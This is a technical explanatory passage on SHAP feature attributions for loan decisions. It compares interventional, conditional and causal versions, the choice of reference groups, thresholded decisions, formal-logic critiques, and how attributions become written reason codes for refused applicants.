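Reference data can also be too artificial to be useful. Some versions of SHAP draw each feature's reference value uniformly from its whole possible range. When Merrick and Taly did this for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, nearly all of the attribution went to capital gains, though the person had none. More than 90% of people in the data had no capital gains, but almost every randomly generated reference case had some.

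### Credit for a feature outside the formula

Conditional SHAP gives the same applicant a different explanation. In this population, everyone with short employment also has a late payment, so the expected score rises from 22.5 to 35 when N becomes known, even though the formula has no term for N. If debt is already known, the expected score rises from 32.5 to 50. The conditional and interventional outputs differ only for these two of the eight coalitions.

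| Version | Base value | High debt | Late payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 22.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Conditional | 22.5 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Both sets add up to 27.5. But the leading reason has changed from the late payment to high debt, and short employment now has 7.1 points even though that field cannot affect the score.

Debt ranks first only because some of the late payment's credit now goes to short employment. If the lender leaves short employment out of the explanation, the conditional values return to 15 for the late payment and 12.5 for debt. Including short employment, which the model doesn't use, therefore reverses the ranking of two features that it does use.

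In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same thing with health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, body mass index received credit and the other features lost some, although the model had never used it.

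Janzing and colleagues explain why this doesn't strictly break the rule that a feature without effect gets zero. Shapley's axiom applies to v, and under the conditional rule N changes v even though it doesn't change f, the model. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that a feature the model ignores gets zero. In a diabetes model that Sundararajan and Najmi tested, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, and conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero attributions.

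### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute goes back to a 2017 paper in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, then assumed that features were independent to make the values easier to calculate. That assumption turns the conditional rule into the interventional one, so the software's values differed from the theoretical ones whenever features were correlated. Researchers have since tried to correct either the theory or the software.

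Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. To correct this in KernelSHAP, they offer several ways to estimate which feature values are likely given the ones present. In a mortgage-default model with 28 features, they put related features into 12 groups and added up the attributions in each. For one borrower, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP.

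Janzing and colleagues argue that the software was right and the theory needed correcting. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a model. A person's debt, employment and late payments affect one another in ways that may be unknown. The causes within the model are simple, because the inputs determine the output and anyone can change one input without changing the others. To measure an input's effect, they therefore recommend setting it and drawing the other inputs from their usual distribution, regardless of how they correlate with it. This is why the method is called "interventional".

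Both groups ran experiments, but these show only how well software estimates a quantity, not whether that quantity is the right one to report. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against conditional values, which they call the true Shapley values, and found that their methods were more accurate. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, took the interventional formula as the truth, and found that interventional SHAP performed better.

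Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a default model on Lending Club data and imagined that applicants could set their worst features to the average, one at a time, in the order SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was close to guaranteed, since in a linear model the interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. It still shows a practical problem with the conditional ranking, which can lead an applicant to work on a feature the model doesn't use.

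Their second test favoured conditional SHAP. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones, and it often picked the wrong one. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, so they identified more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory would want that, because they would be using the model only to find those genes.

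Chen and colleagues also got similar results by training a different model that itself spread weight over correlated genes and explaining it with interventional SHAP. Training that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

A lender has to account for its own model, so its case is much closer to the first test. Grouping features can remove some of the disagreement. The conditional values for the late payment and short employment add up to 14.2, which puts the pair back ahead of debt at 13.3. If the lender instead treats the two as one feature from the start, both versions give the pair 15 and debt 12.5. But the lender then can't tell the applicant which of the two the model used.

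### Combinations that no applicant has

Interventional SHAP has its own weakness, which is that some of its hybrids combine the applicant's values with other people's in ways that never occur. Nobody in the loan population has both short employment and no late payment, but the method still runs the model on that combination. This does no harm with the lender's formula, because N has no effect in it.

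Suppose, however, that training had produced a formula with one more term that adds 40 points for short employment without a late payment. No real applicant has that combination, so both formulas give every real applicant the same score, and no test on this population could tell them apart. The interventional explanation of our applicant still changes. Debt stays at 12.5 points, but the late payment drops from 15 to 5 and short employment rises from 0 to 10. The conditional values remain 13.3, 7.1 and 7.1.

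The best argument for the conditional rule is that interventional explanations can use the model's output for combinations of feature values that are missing from its training data. The model learned nothing from these combinations, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, yet it can appear in the explanation as a reason for refusing a real person.

However, a combination missing from the population can still occur in the lender's system. If the late payment belongs to another customer and a reviewer deletes it, the model receives the missing combination of high debt, short employment and no late payment. The original formula then gives 15 and the lender approves the loan, while the formula with the extra term gives 55. Only the interventional explanation had reflected this difference between the models. The objection is stronger for combinations that no correction could produce,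 such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible cases, but the estimates it needs can be unreliable. The simplest method averages the past cases that match the applicant exactly, which fails when the data are so precise that no one else shares her income, debt or account age. Each fact alone then singles her out, and every feature gets the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of random noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Also counting near matches helped, but the attributions then depended on how close a match had to be, and they found no clear way to set that limit.

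When features are strongly correlated, both versions therefore rely on something the data can't supply. Interventional SHAP relies on the model's behaviour where there are no cases, and conditional SHAP relies on a second statistical model of how the features depend on one another. With interventional SHAP, a lender can at least inspect the hybrids and remove correlated inputs before it trains the model. Chen and colleagues note that the two versions agree when the features are independent.

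### Causal versions

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject Janzing's separation between a model's inputs and the real world. They argue that people explain events by their causes, and that a cause can work through other features. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Interventional SHAP gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 °C, although that is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The causal version can credit the season for its indirect effect through temperature.

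The last row uses the method of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which considers only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects. This requires knowing what causes what, which correlations don't reveal. In the loan example, short employment and late payments always occur together, and several causal explanations would fit.

| Assumption | High debt | Late payment | Short employment |
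|---|---|---|---|
| Short employment causes late payments | 13.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Late payments cause short employment | 12.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Illness causes both | 12.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Short employment causes late payments, and causes always come first | 13.3 | 0 | 14.2 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. In the last row, the late payment gets an attribution of zero, although it is the only one of the two features in the formula. Heskes and colleagues accept that a strict order can be useful for a chain of events in time, since people often blame the root cause, but they also show a drawback. In one of their examples, two features get ¼ each. Declaring that one precedes the other changes the attributions to 0 and ½, even though neither feature affects the other.

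Causal values suit someone who wants to understand how circumstances lead to scores and has good evidence about the causes. They still explain only the score, not whether the applicant will default. Few lenders could defend a complete causal diagram of their application form. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal versions out of their study because the assumptions these versions require are often incompatible with fast production systems.

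### Matching the comparison to the question

An applicant who asks why the lender refused her needs an explanation of the model that made the recommendation, and the natural comparison is with approved applicants. Interventional SHAP with those applicants as the reference data gives 30 points for the late payment, 10 for high debt and none for short employment. Re-scoring her application gives the same order, since she would score 15 and get the loan without the late payment, but would score 20 and still be refused without the high debt.

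The group of approved applicants can be narrower. Merrick and Taly suggest that a student who got a B+ would learn most from a comparison with work that got an A−. The nearest approved applicants here have high debt only and score 15, and compared with them, the late payment accounts for all 35 points of the difference. This comparison explains what kept her from approval, but not everything that raised her score, because it assigns no points to the high debt she shares with them.

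Sundararajan and Najmi propose choosing a reference case that shares the features an applicant can't change, such as age. The explanation would then leave out age. That makes sense for advice on what to do next, but it is dangerous as a statement of reasons, because age would get zero even if the model had added 20 points for it. Lenders should therefore fix the reference group for each purpose before they see the case, and keep advice separate from reasons.

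A reviewer who checks the file for mistakes needs to know which entries could have changed the score. Conditional SHAP is a poor guide for this because it ranks short employment equal to the late payment, so the reviewer would spend as long verifying a field that has no effect. Interventional values point to the late payment and the debt. Once the reviewer doubts a particular entry, the best reference is the same application with that entry corrected. Only one feature then differs, so its attribution equals the change in score, which is 35 points for the late payment. Re-scoring the application gives the same number without SHAP. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of SHAP with fraud analysts and found that none improved performance, so choosing a suitable version does not guarantee better reviews.

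An auditor looking for discrimination needs to find out whether the model uses a protected characteristic directly and whether other features act as proxies for it. Suppose N recorded the applicant's sex instead of short employment, and still matched L in every file. Interventional SHAP correctly gives sex 0 points because the formula doesn't contain it. Conditional SHAP gives it 7.1 points, which shows the auditor that the score carries information about sex.

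Now suppose the lender replaces L with N throughout the formula, so that the model penalises people for their sex and ignores late payments. Every applicant's score and conditional values stay the same, but the interventional values change to 15 for sex and 0 for the late payment. An auditor with only the conditional explanation couldn't tell whether the model penalises people for their sex or for late payments.

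Merrick and Taly give a similar example with a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no women. For a man who is a good lifter, conditional SHAP gives 0.05 each to being male and lifting well, while interventional SHAP gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, in which an auditor sees credit assigned to a protected characteristic and wrongly claims that the model uses it.

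The auditor should therefore start with the list of inputs and the interventional values to detect direct use. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the excluded characteristic to a conditional explanation to find stand-ins for it, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find them. The correlation analysis is probably the better first step, because it doesn't divide the result among overlapping features. A conditional value of 7.1 shows only that sex and the score are associated. Whether the lender may use the late payment despite that association depends on how well the late payment predicts default and on what the law allows.

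## When SHAP values misstate the reason for a decision

SHAP divides a score among the model's inputs, but a lender decides by checking whether the score passes a cutoff. An explanation can therefore give an applicant the wrong reason even when it is calculated correctly and uses a sensible reference group.

The lender refuses any loan applicant who scores 20 or more. Under its formula, every applicant with a late payment scores at least 20, and every applicant without one scores at most 15. The applicant was therefore refused because of her late payment, and her high debt made no difference. If she pays off the debt and applies again, she will score 20 and the lender will refuse her again. The SHAP values make the debt and the late payment look like reasons of similar weight, because they divide up the 45 points between her score and that of someone with no marks against them, attributing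 20 to the debt and 25 to the late payment.

### Subtraction and re-scoring

Suppose a reviewer suspects that the late payment belongs to another customer and wants to know the score without it. Running the model again without the late payment gives 15, an approval. Subtracting the late payment's 25 points on the waterfall chart from the score of 50 gives 25, which is still a refusal, so a reviewer who relied on the chart might decide that the error doesn't matter.

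Subtraction fails because the 25 points are an average. The late payment adds 15 points to an application with low debt and 35 to one with high debt, and this applicant has high debt. Subtraction is reliable only if the model has no joint terms and the reference value equals the corrected value. The formula 5 + 20D + 25L, for example, has no joint terms, so deleting a late payment always lowers the score by 25. But if half of the reference applicants have late payments, SHAP assigns only 12.5 points to hers.

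The SHAP values alone don't show whether subtraction will work. The three lenders below all refuse at 20 and give this applicant 50 points. For all three, comparing this applicant with one who has no marks gives attributions of 20, 25 and 0.

| Lender's formula | High debt only | Late payment only | What would get her the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 20D + 25L | 25, refusal | 30, refusal | Removing both marks |
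| 5 + 10D + 15L + 20DL | 15, approval | 20, refusal | Removing the late payment |
| 5 + 5D + 10L + 30DL | 10, approval | 15, approval | Removing either mark |

The middle row describes the lender in the running example. The same SHAP explanation fits three decision rules, and each rule calls for different advice to the applicant. Re-scoring the application with each mark removed in turn shows which rule applies.

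### Explaining the decision instead of the score

One remedy is to compute SHAP values for the refusal itself, coded as 1 or 0. For this lender, those values correctly attribute the refusal entirely to the late payment.

For the other two lenders, the remedy gives each mark ½. One of them refuses anyone with either mark, and the other refuses only people with both. An applicant with both marks would get the same explanation from each lender, but if she cleared one mark, only the second lender would give her a loan.

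An explanation of the decision also omits how far the score is from the cutoff. Someone with a late payment and low debt scores 20, at the cutoff, and gets the same explanation as the applicant who scores 50. The attributions also depend on the cutoff. If the lender raised it from 20 to 21, a late payment alone would no longer be enough for refusal, and the attributions for the applicant who scores 50 would change from 0 and 1 to ½ and ½. The new attributions are correct because the decision rule has changed, but someone comparing letters from before and after the change could easily think the lender had changed its model.

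SHAP can also give credit to the wrong feature when a model's output is yes or no. The clearest examples come from researchers who study explanations with formal logic.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared SHAP values with a strict definition of what a decision depends on. Under this definition, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In a second 2023 paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they call a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

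For the lender in the running example, the late payment alone is the only minimal sufficient set, so debt and short employment are irrelevant to the refusal. The lender that refuses for either mark has two such sets, debt alone and the late payment alone. The lender that refuses only for both marks together has one set, containing both. The minimal sufficient sets therefore distinguish all three lenders in the table, which their SHAP values could not do.

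The relevant features are also exactly those that appear in at least one minimal set of features that someone could change to reverse the decision. An irrelevant feature therefore plays no part in any minimal reason for the decision or in any minimal way to reverse it.

SHAP values don't follow this division, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) show in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a model that has two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. In the case they explain, both features are 1. Changing x₂ would leave the output at 1, so x₂ is irrelevant and x₁ is relevant. But with all four combinations as reference data, x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25.

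Splitting the average into its separate comparisons shows how this happens.

| Reference case (x₁, x₂) | Reference output | x₁ gets | x₂ gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The relevant feature lowers the output in one comparison and raises it in another, and the two effects cancel. All of the irrelevant feature's SHAP value comes from the comparison with (0, 0). There, one of the two feature orders adds x₂ while x₁ is still 0, which raises the output from −0.5 to 1.5. x₂ does have this effect, but only when x₁ is 0, which it isn't here.

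*Explainability is NOT a Game* gives an example where SHAP values mislead even though the output they explain is the yes-or-no decision itself. A decision tree with four features outputs 1 only when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Changing any one of the other three features would turn it into 1, while changing x₁ would have no effect. Yet x₁, which is irrelevant in this case, gets the largest SHAP value. The result depends heavily on the reference data.

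| Reference data | x₁ | x₂, x₃ and x₄, each |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 combinations | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| One case with every feature at 1 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| The three cases with answer 1 | 0 | −0.33 |

The single reference case makes the problem worse. Early experiments in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also suggested that such baselines are more problematic than averages. Comparing with the cases that got the opposite answer solves the problem here, which is another reason to compare a refused applicant with approved ones. This comparison doesn't always work, though. In the two-feature example, it still gives x₁ a value of zero and raises the value of x₂ to 0.5.

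To find out how common these problems are, *Explainability is NOT a Game* examines every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. This leaves 65,534 functions, each with 16 possible cases.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
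| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The paper emphasizes the percentage of functions affected, but the percentage of cases matters more to a lender, because each letter it sends explains one case. Misranking features in 10% of cases is bad enough, though the worst error, ranking an irrelevant feature first, is rare. Neither figure is an estimate for credit models, because the count treats every possible function as equally likely, and most of those functions look nothing like a model anyone would train.

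Larger models can also have these problems. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with them exist for any number of features above two or three, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples with continuous outputs, including models whose output never jumps. These results show that such models exist, but not how often a model trained on loan data would behave this way.

### Relevance answers a different question

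A defender of SHAP can reply that none of this is an error. Relevance concerns what guarantees this particular answer, while SHAP measures how the average output changes as features take on the applicant's values. In the two-feature example, it is true both that x₁ guarantees the answer and that x₂ changes the average.

Huang and Marques-Silva mention a version of this objection, that some methods are meant to rank features rather than select a sufficient set. They are concerned that if an irrelevant feature ranks first, the person reading the ranking will examine the wrong part of the file. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also notes that the meaning of Shapley values as measures of importance remains ambiguous.

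Relevance has two weaknesses. It does not measure how much a feature matters, and it takes into account every combination of values, including combinations that no applicant has. If the lender's formula had the extra 40-point term for short employment without a late payment, short employment would guarantee a score of at least 20 and so become relevant to the refusal, although the term changes no real applicant's score. Interventional SHAP also takes into account combinations that no applicant has.

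The reply works for someone who wants to know how the score reached 50. Debt did add points, and those points would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates. The reply works much less well for a refusal letter, because the applicant wants to know what the decision depended on, and relevance comes closer to answering that than an average change in points does.

### Corrected scores

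The critics don't reject Shapley's formula itself. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function v(S), which in ordinary SHAP is an average output. In the corrected version that they later adopted, the formula stays the same and the value function becomes

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the decision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

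A feature now gets credit only when it completes a sufficient set. Political scientists measure voting power similarly, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the loan example, the late payment gets 1 and the other features get 0. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and each of the other three gets ⅓. A feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

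The corrected scores still give each mark ½, whether the lender refuses applicants with either mark or only those with both. They are also never negative and aren't measured in points, so they can't show whether a feature helped the applicant or how far she was from the cutoff. A list of the minimal sufficient sets would be more useful to her than scores calculated from them.

They are also harder to compute. For a complex model, no practical method can check every combination of the remaining features. The critics' software, nuSHAP, instead searches a sample of cases for one that matches the applicant on the features in S but gets a different decision. If it finds none, it treats S as sufficient, but this is guaranteed only within the sample. The method can fail badly if the sample is a file of real applicants and one entry, such as an exact income, is unique to her. The search then finds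 no other case with that entry, so the entry appears sufficient by itself.

### Disagreement between methods

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets, giving both tools the same sampled inputs. They measured agreement on the top five features with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. They gave the first few places the most weight.

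They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, but the overlap they measured varied widely between datasets. It averaged 0.84 on the small iris dataset, about 0.7 on another, and below 0.1 on the dataset where it was lowest. On census income data it averaged 0.31 to 0.37, depending on whether they ranked SHAP values with or without their signs. The overlap for individual people in that dataset ranged from less than 0.1 to about 0.9 or higher, so the two methods gave almost the same reasons for some people and almost entirely different reasons for others.

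nuSHAP's own developers ran this comparison. Some of the disagreement may also come from ties, since many features can have a corrected score of exactly zero and the software still has to put them in some order. Because the methods measure different things, low overlap doesn't show which of them is wrong.

SHAP software can also produce values that differ from exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva calculated exact values for a class of logical circuits and found that the resulting order of features almost never matched the SHAP tool's. Their exact values assume that every combination of inputs is equally common, so a difference in reference data could explain part of the mismatch.

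Other families of explanation methods also disagree. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) cites earlier studies which found that explanation methods are sensitive to their settings and often give widely different results. A lender that tries several methods and keeps the explanation it prefers is in effect choosing its own reason for the decision. A model's owner can also make the attributions look harmless.

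### Limits that no better calculation removes

You can't answer some questions about a model from its SHAP values, even when they are accurate, such as how a score would change if a feature changed. Suppose a model has a single feature, the debt ratio. The applicant's ratio is 60%, the reference ratio is 30%, and her score is 10 points higher than the reference score. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the two scores, so the debt ratio's value is 10. It is 10 whether the score climbs steadily from 30% to 60%, or jumps by 15 points at 35% and then drifts down by 5. If she lowered her ratio to 55%, her score would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

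Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) generalised this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems apply to methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference from the reference output and, for a sum of two models, equal the sum of each model's attributions. The theorems also assume a class of models flexible enough to behave in one way near the case and offset that behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, inferring from the attributions alone how the model responds to a change may be no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it, which for a refused applicant means re-scoring.

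Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation narrows down the models a lender could be using. They start with all the models that give the same prediction for a case, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, which roughly means that its models are less able to fit random labels.

In the example of the three lenders, if we know that a lender's formula has the form a + bD + cL + dDL, the explanation determines the base value a and the sums b + d/2 and c + d/2. It does not determine d, and each value of d gives a different formula with the same score and attributions. If we also know that the lender uses no joint term, d is zero and the explanation determines the whole formula.

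Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general, even when its values are exact. It is informative if the trees are shallow. Their proof for a related method, which reports the slope of the model's output at the case, gives an idea of why complexity matters. One can alter any model with the right prediction in a tiny region around the case until its slope matches the explanation, without changing its output for any of the other sampled cases. Learning the slope therefore reveals nothing about those outputs.

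They conclude that such explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case. That is too strong when an explanation is used only to divide one score, since the applicant's 20 and 25 points do describe how the model scored particular combinations of her marks. But people usually also use an explanation to predict what a correction would do or how the lender would treat someone similar, and the theorem is a serious objection to those uses.

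Both papers depend on the model being flexible. Günther and colleagues also cite the 2020 critique by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, which gives examples of Shapley values misrepresenting contributions when features depend on one another in complicated ways. A lender that knows its model is additive has much stronger grounds for relying on SHAP values, because each feature's attribution then describes that feature's effect without any joint terms.

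### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to explaining complex models after the fact in high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody can be sure that the explanation is right about the case at hand. She recommended models that people can read, such as short decision trees and scoring systems with a few terms. She also disputed that such models are usually less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features.

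The usual defence of separate explanations is that they work with any model, so an organisation doesn't have to give up accuracy. A lender can train a readable model on the same data and compare the two models' errors to see whether it would give up any. If the readable model does about as well, the case for SHAP is weak.

Marques-Silva (2023) argues in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that decision trees and rule lists, though widely regarded as interpretable, don't necessarily give short explanations. For example, if the loan model is written as a tree that splits on debt first, this applicant goes down the high-debt branch and then the late-payment branch, to a score of 50. Someone who explained the refusal from her path would name both debt and the late payment as reasons, which is the same mistake that the SHAP values encouraged. The tree needs both splits to produce the right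 scores, so the mistake doesn't mean that the tree is badly built.

This is a good argument against reading reasons straight off a tree, but it doesn't strengthen the case for SHAP. With a small tree, software can find the minimal sufficient sets quickly and exactly, and report that the late payment alone was enough. Létoffé and colleagues note that there are fast algorithms for finding such a set in several families of models. With thousands of trees, the search may be impractical. A readable model thus makes it possible to find a correct short reason, but someone still has to search for it.

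### Checks on a single explanation

A lender that keeps its complex model can still test an explanation before anyone relies on it. The most useful test is to re-score the application with one entry at a time replaced by a realistic alternative, such as the corrected value or one typical of approved applicants. For this applicant, removing the late payment is the only single change that leads to approval. If removing the top-ranked reason doesn't change the decision, the lender shouldn't present it as the reason for refusal.

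For the lender that refuses for either mark, testing one entry at a time would make both marks look harmless, because changing only one would not alter the refusal. The lender should therefore test pairs as well. For a model with 20 features, that means 20 single changes and 190 pairs, far fewer than the millions of runs in a full SHAP calculation. Linked entries have to change together. If the form contains debt, income and the ratio of the two, correcting the debt without recalculating the ratio creates an application that nobody could submit.

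Re-scoring can also keep one of the applicant's entries and take all the others from reference applicants. The lender refused the 10 of its last 100 applicants who had a late payment. If all 100 had a late payment and nothing else changed, it would refuse all of them, but if all 100 had high debt instead, it would still refuse 10. This takes 100 runs per feature and shows that a late payment is enough for refusal in this group and that high debt has no effect on the refusal rate.

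It is also worth repeating the explanation with a second reference group that the lender chose in advance. A change in the ranking isn't necessarily an error, because each explanation compares the applicant with a different group, but the lender then has to say which group it used when it gives the reason.

If the software samples coalitions, the lender should also repeat the run with different random seeds. With any SHAP software, the lender can explain a few slightly altered copies of the application, such as ones with a debt ratio of 41% or 43% instead of 42%. This is a rough version of the neighbourhood guarantee that Günther and colleagues recommend. If such a small difference changes the main reason, that reason is a poor basis for a letter, even though each explanation is correct for its own case.

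None of these tests shows whether the model had any basis for its score. A model will score an applicant unlike anyone in its training data, and SHAP will divide that score among the features as it would any other. The lender therefore needs a separate flag for unusual inputs. Checking that each entry falls within its normal range catches some of them but misses odd combinations of ordinary values. A better flag also counts how many training cases resemble the whole application, or measures the distance to the nearest ones.

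The flag should also cover re-scored applications. If short employment and late payments always occur together in the training data, deleting this applicant's late payment creates a combination that the data doesn't contain. The new score may then be close to arbitrary, so the reviewer should see a warning next to it.

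## Turning SHAP values into written reasons

A refused applicant usually gets a few sentences rather than a waterfall chart, so the lender has to turn a list of signed SHAP values into a short list of reasons. SHAP leaves several choices about how to do this open, and they can change the main reason even when every attribution is correct.

### From attributions to a list of reasons

A lender can do the conversion in six steps.

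1. Choose the reference data and the output scale. For a refusal, these are normally approved applicants and the scale on which the lender sets its cutoff.
2. Group the features that express one fact, and find an attribution for each group.
3. Keep the groups that pushed the score towards refusal. These have positive values if the score measures risk and negative values if a higher score is better.
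4. Rank them by size.
5. Cut the list at a fixed number of reasons, or at the point where they cover a set share of the adverse points.
6. Replace each group's name with plain wording that includes the applicant's own value.

Compared with approved applicants, the applicant in the running example has 30 points for the late payment, 10 for high debt and none for short employment. Step 3 removes short employment and step 4 puts the late payment first. Re-scoring then removes high debt as a reason for refusal, because it made no difference to the decision.

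Grouping matters more in larger models. Suppose another lender's model uses three measures of income, and a refused applicant has these adverse attributions:

| Feature | Points | Rank alone | Rank after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Recent credit applications | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Monthly income | 6 | 3 (tied) | 1, as "income" with 18 points |
| Annual income | 6 | 3 (tied) | 1, as "income" with 18 points |
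| Income per household member | 6 | 3 (tied) | 1, as "income" with 18 points |
| Age of oldest account | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If the lender skips the grouping and gives two reasons, it will name debt and recent credit applications, and the applicant will never learn that low income counted against her the most. If it gives four reasons, two of them will be about income.

A lender has to group the values before it removes the favourable ones. If annual income had −4 points instead of 6, the income group would total 8 and rank behind credit applications. If the lender removed the −4 first, the group would total 12 and rank ahead of credit applications. Because a lender could raise or lower a reason's rank by changing the groups, it should fix them before it sees any case.

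Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, group a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use, because any two determine the third. They warn that a group's Shapley value is not in general the sum of its members' values. Suppose a model adds 30 points only when low income, irregular income and high debt occur together. Each feature gets 10 points, so the two income features add up to 20. If the software instead treats the two income features as one from the start, income and debt share the 30 points equally and income gets 15. A late payment worth 17 points would then rank ahead of income, whereas it would rank behind income if the separate values were added.

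Calculating the group values directly is better because the letter will present each group as one reason. It also takes little computation, since six groups form only 64 coalitions for each reference applicant, so Sudjianto and Burakov could compute exact values without sampling.

### Reason codes before SHAP

Lenders were producing lists like this long before SHAP. A traditional scorecard gives points for each characteristic and adds them up, with more points meaning lower risk. To explain a refusal, the lender finds the characteristics on which the applicant lost the most points. Each has a reason code, which stands for a fixed phrase such as "length of credit history". The loss can be measured from the maximum for that characteristic or from an average, and the two can disagree, as in this invented scorecard:

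| Characteristic | Applicant | Maximum | Average of approved applicants | Lost against maximum | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 15 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 60 | 38 | 30 | 8 |

Account age is the main reason when the applicant's points are compared with the maximum, although most approved applicants also fall far short of 60 points. Comparing with the average instead makes the payment record the main reason. The official commentary on American credit rules describes two such averages, one over all applicants and one over those who just passed.

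For a scorecard like this, SHAP adds nothing new. The points lost against the average are the interventional SHAP values for the same reference group, with the sign reversed. The points lost against the maximum are also sign-reversed SHAP values, but the reference is an imaginary applicant with a perfect score.

The older method fails when the effect of one characteristic depends on another. In the loan model, a late payment lowers the score by 15 points when debt is low and by 35 when it is high, so no single entry in a points table is right for everyone. SHAP-based codes average the effect over the feature orders, so the lender can use a more complex model and still produce a ranked list. However, the numbers behind the list are harder to check by hand and no longer show how the score would change if a mark were removed.

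### How far the method changes the reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies the approach to a model that declines credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. For one declined applicant, the age of her credit accounts for almost 60% of the difference from the reference case and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. For another, the largest contributors are credit age and three measures of overdue accounts and amounts. Grouping the three overdue measures makes them by far the most important reason.

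Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice of reference applicants matters. They simulated credit files, trained a model of many decision trees on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 who had narrowly passed, one chosen at random and the other for similarity to the refused applicant, measured by how often the trees sorted them into the same leaves. Switching between the groups changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. The model's errors had a much smaller effect. Because the data were simulated, the true risks were known, and explaining those instead of the model's estimates changed the main reason for only about 7%.

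In their most extreme case, the applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit.

| Group of features | Against random near-passers | Against similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The values are in log-odds. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so credit use hardly set her apart. Everyone in the similar group had overdue payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice of group as a policy decision. The random group seems safer for stating reasons, because matching on overdue payments makes those payments count for much less in the explanation.

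### Wording each reason

A fixed phrase for each feature isn't enough, as the credit file in Sudjianto and Burakov's example shows. When the file is compared with the random group, its age is the second-largest adverse reason. A lender's standard phrase for that feature would probably be "credit history too short", but her oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulated model assigns lower risk to newer files when credit use is high, an interaction they built in deliberately.

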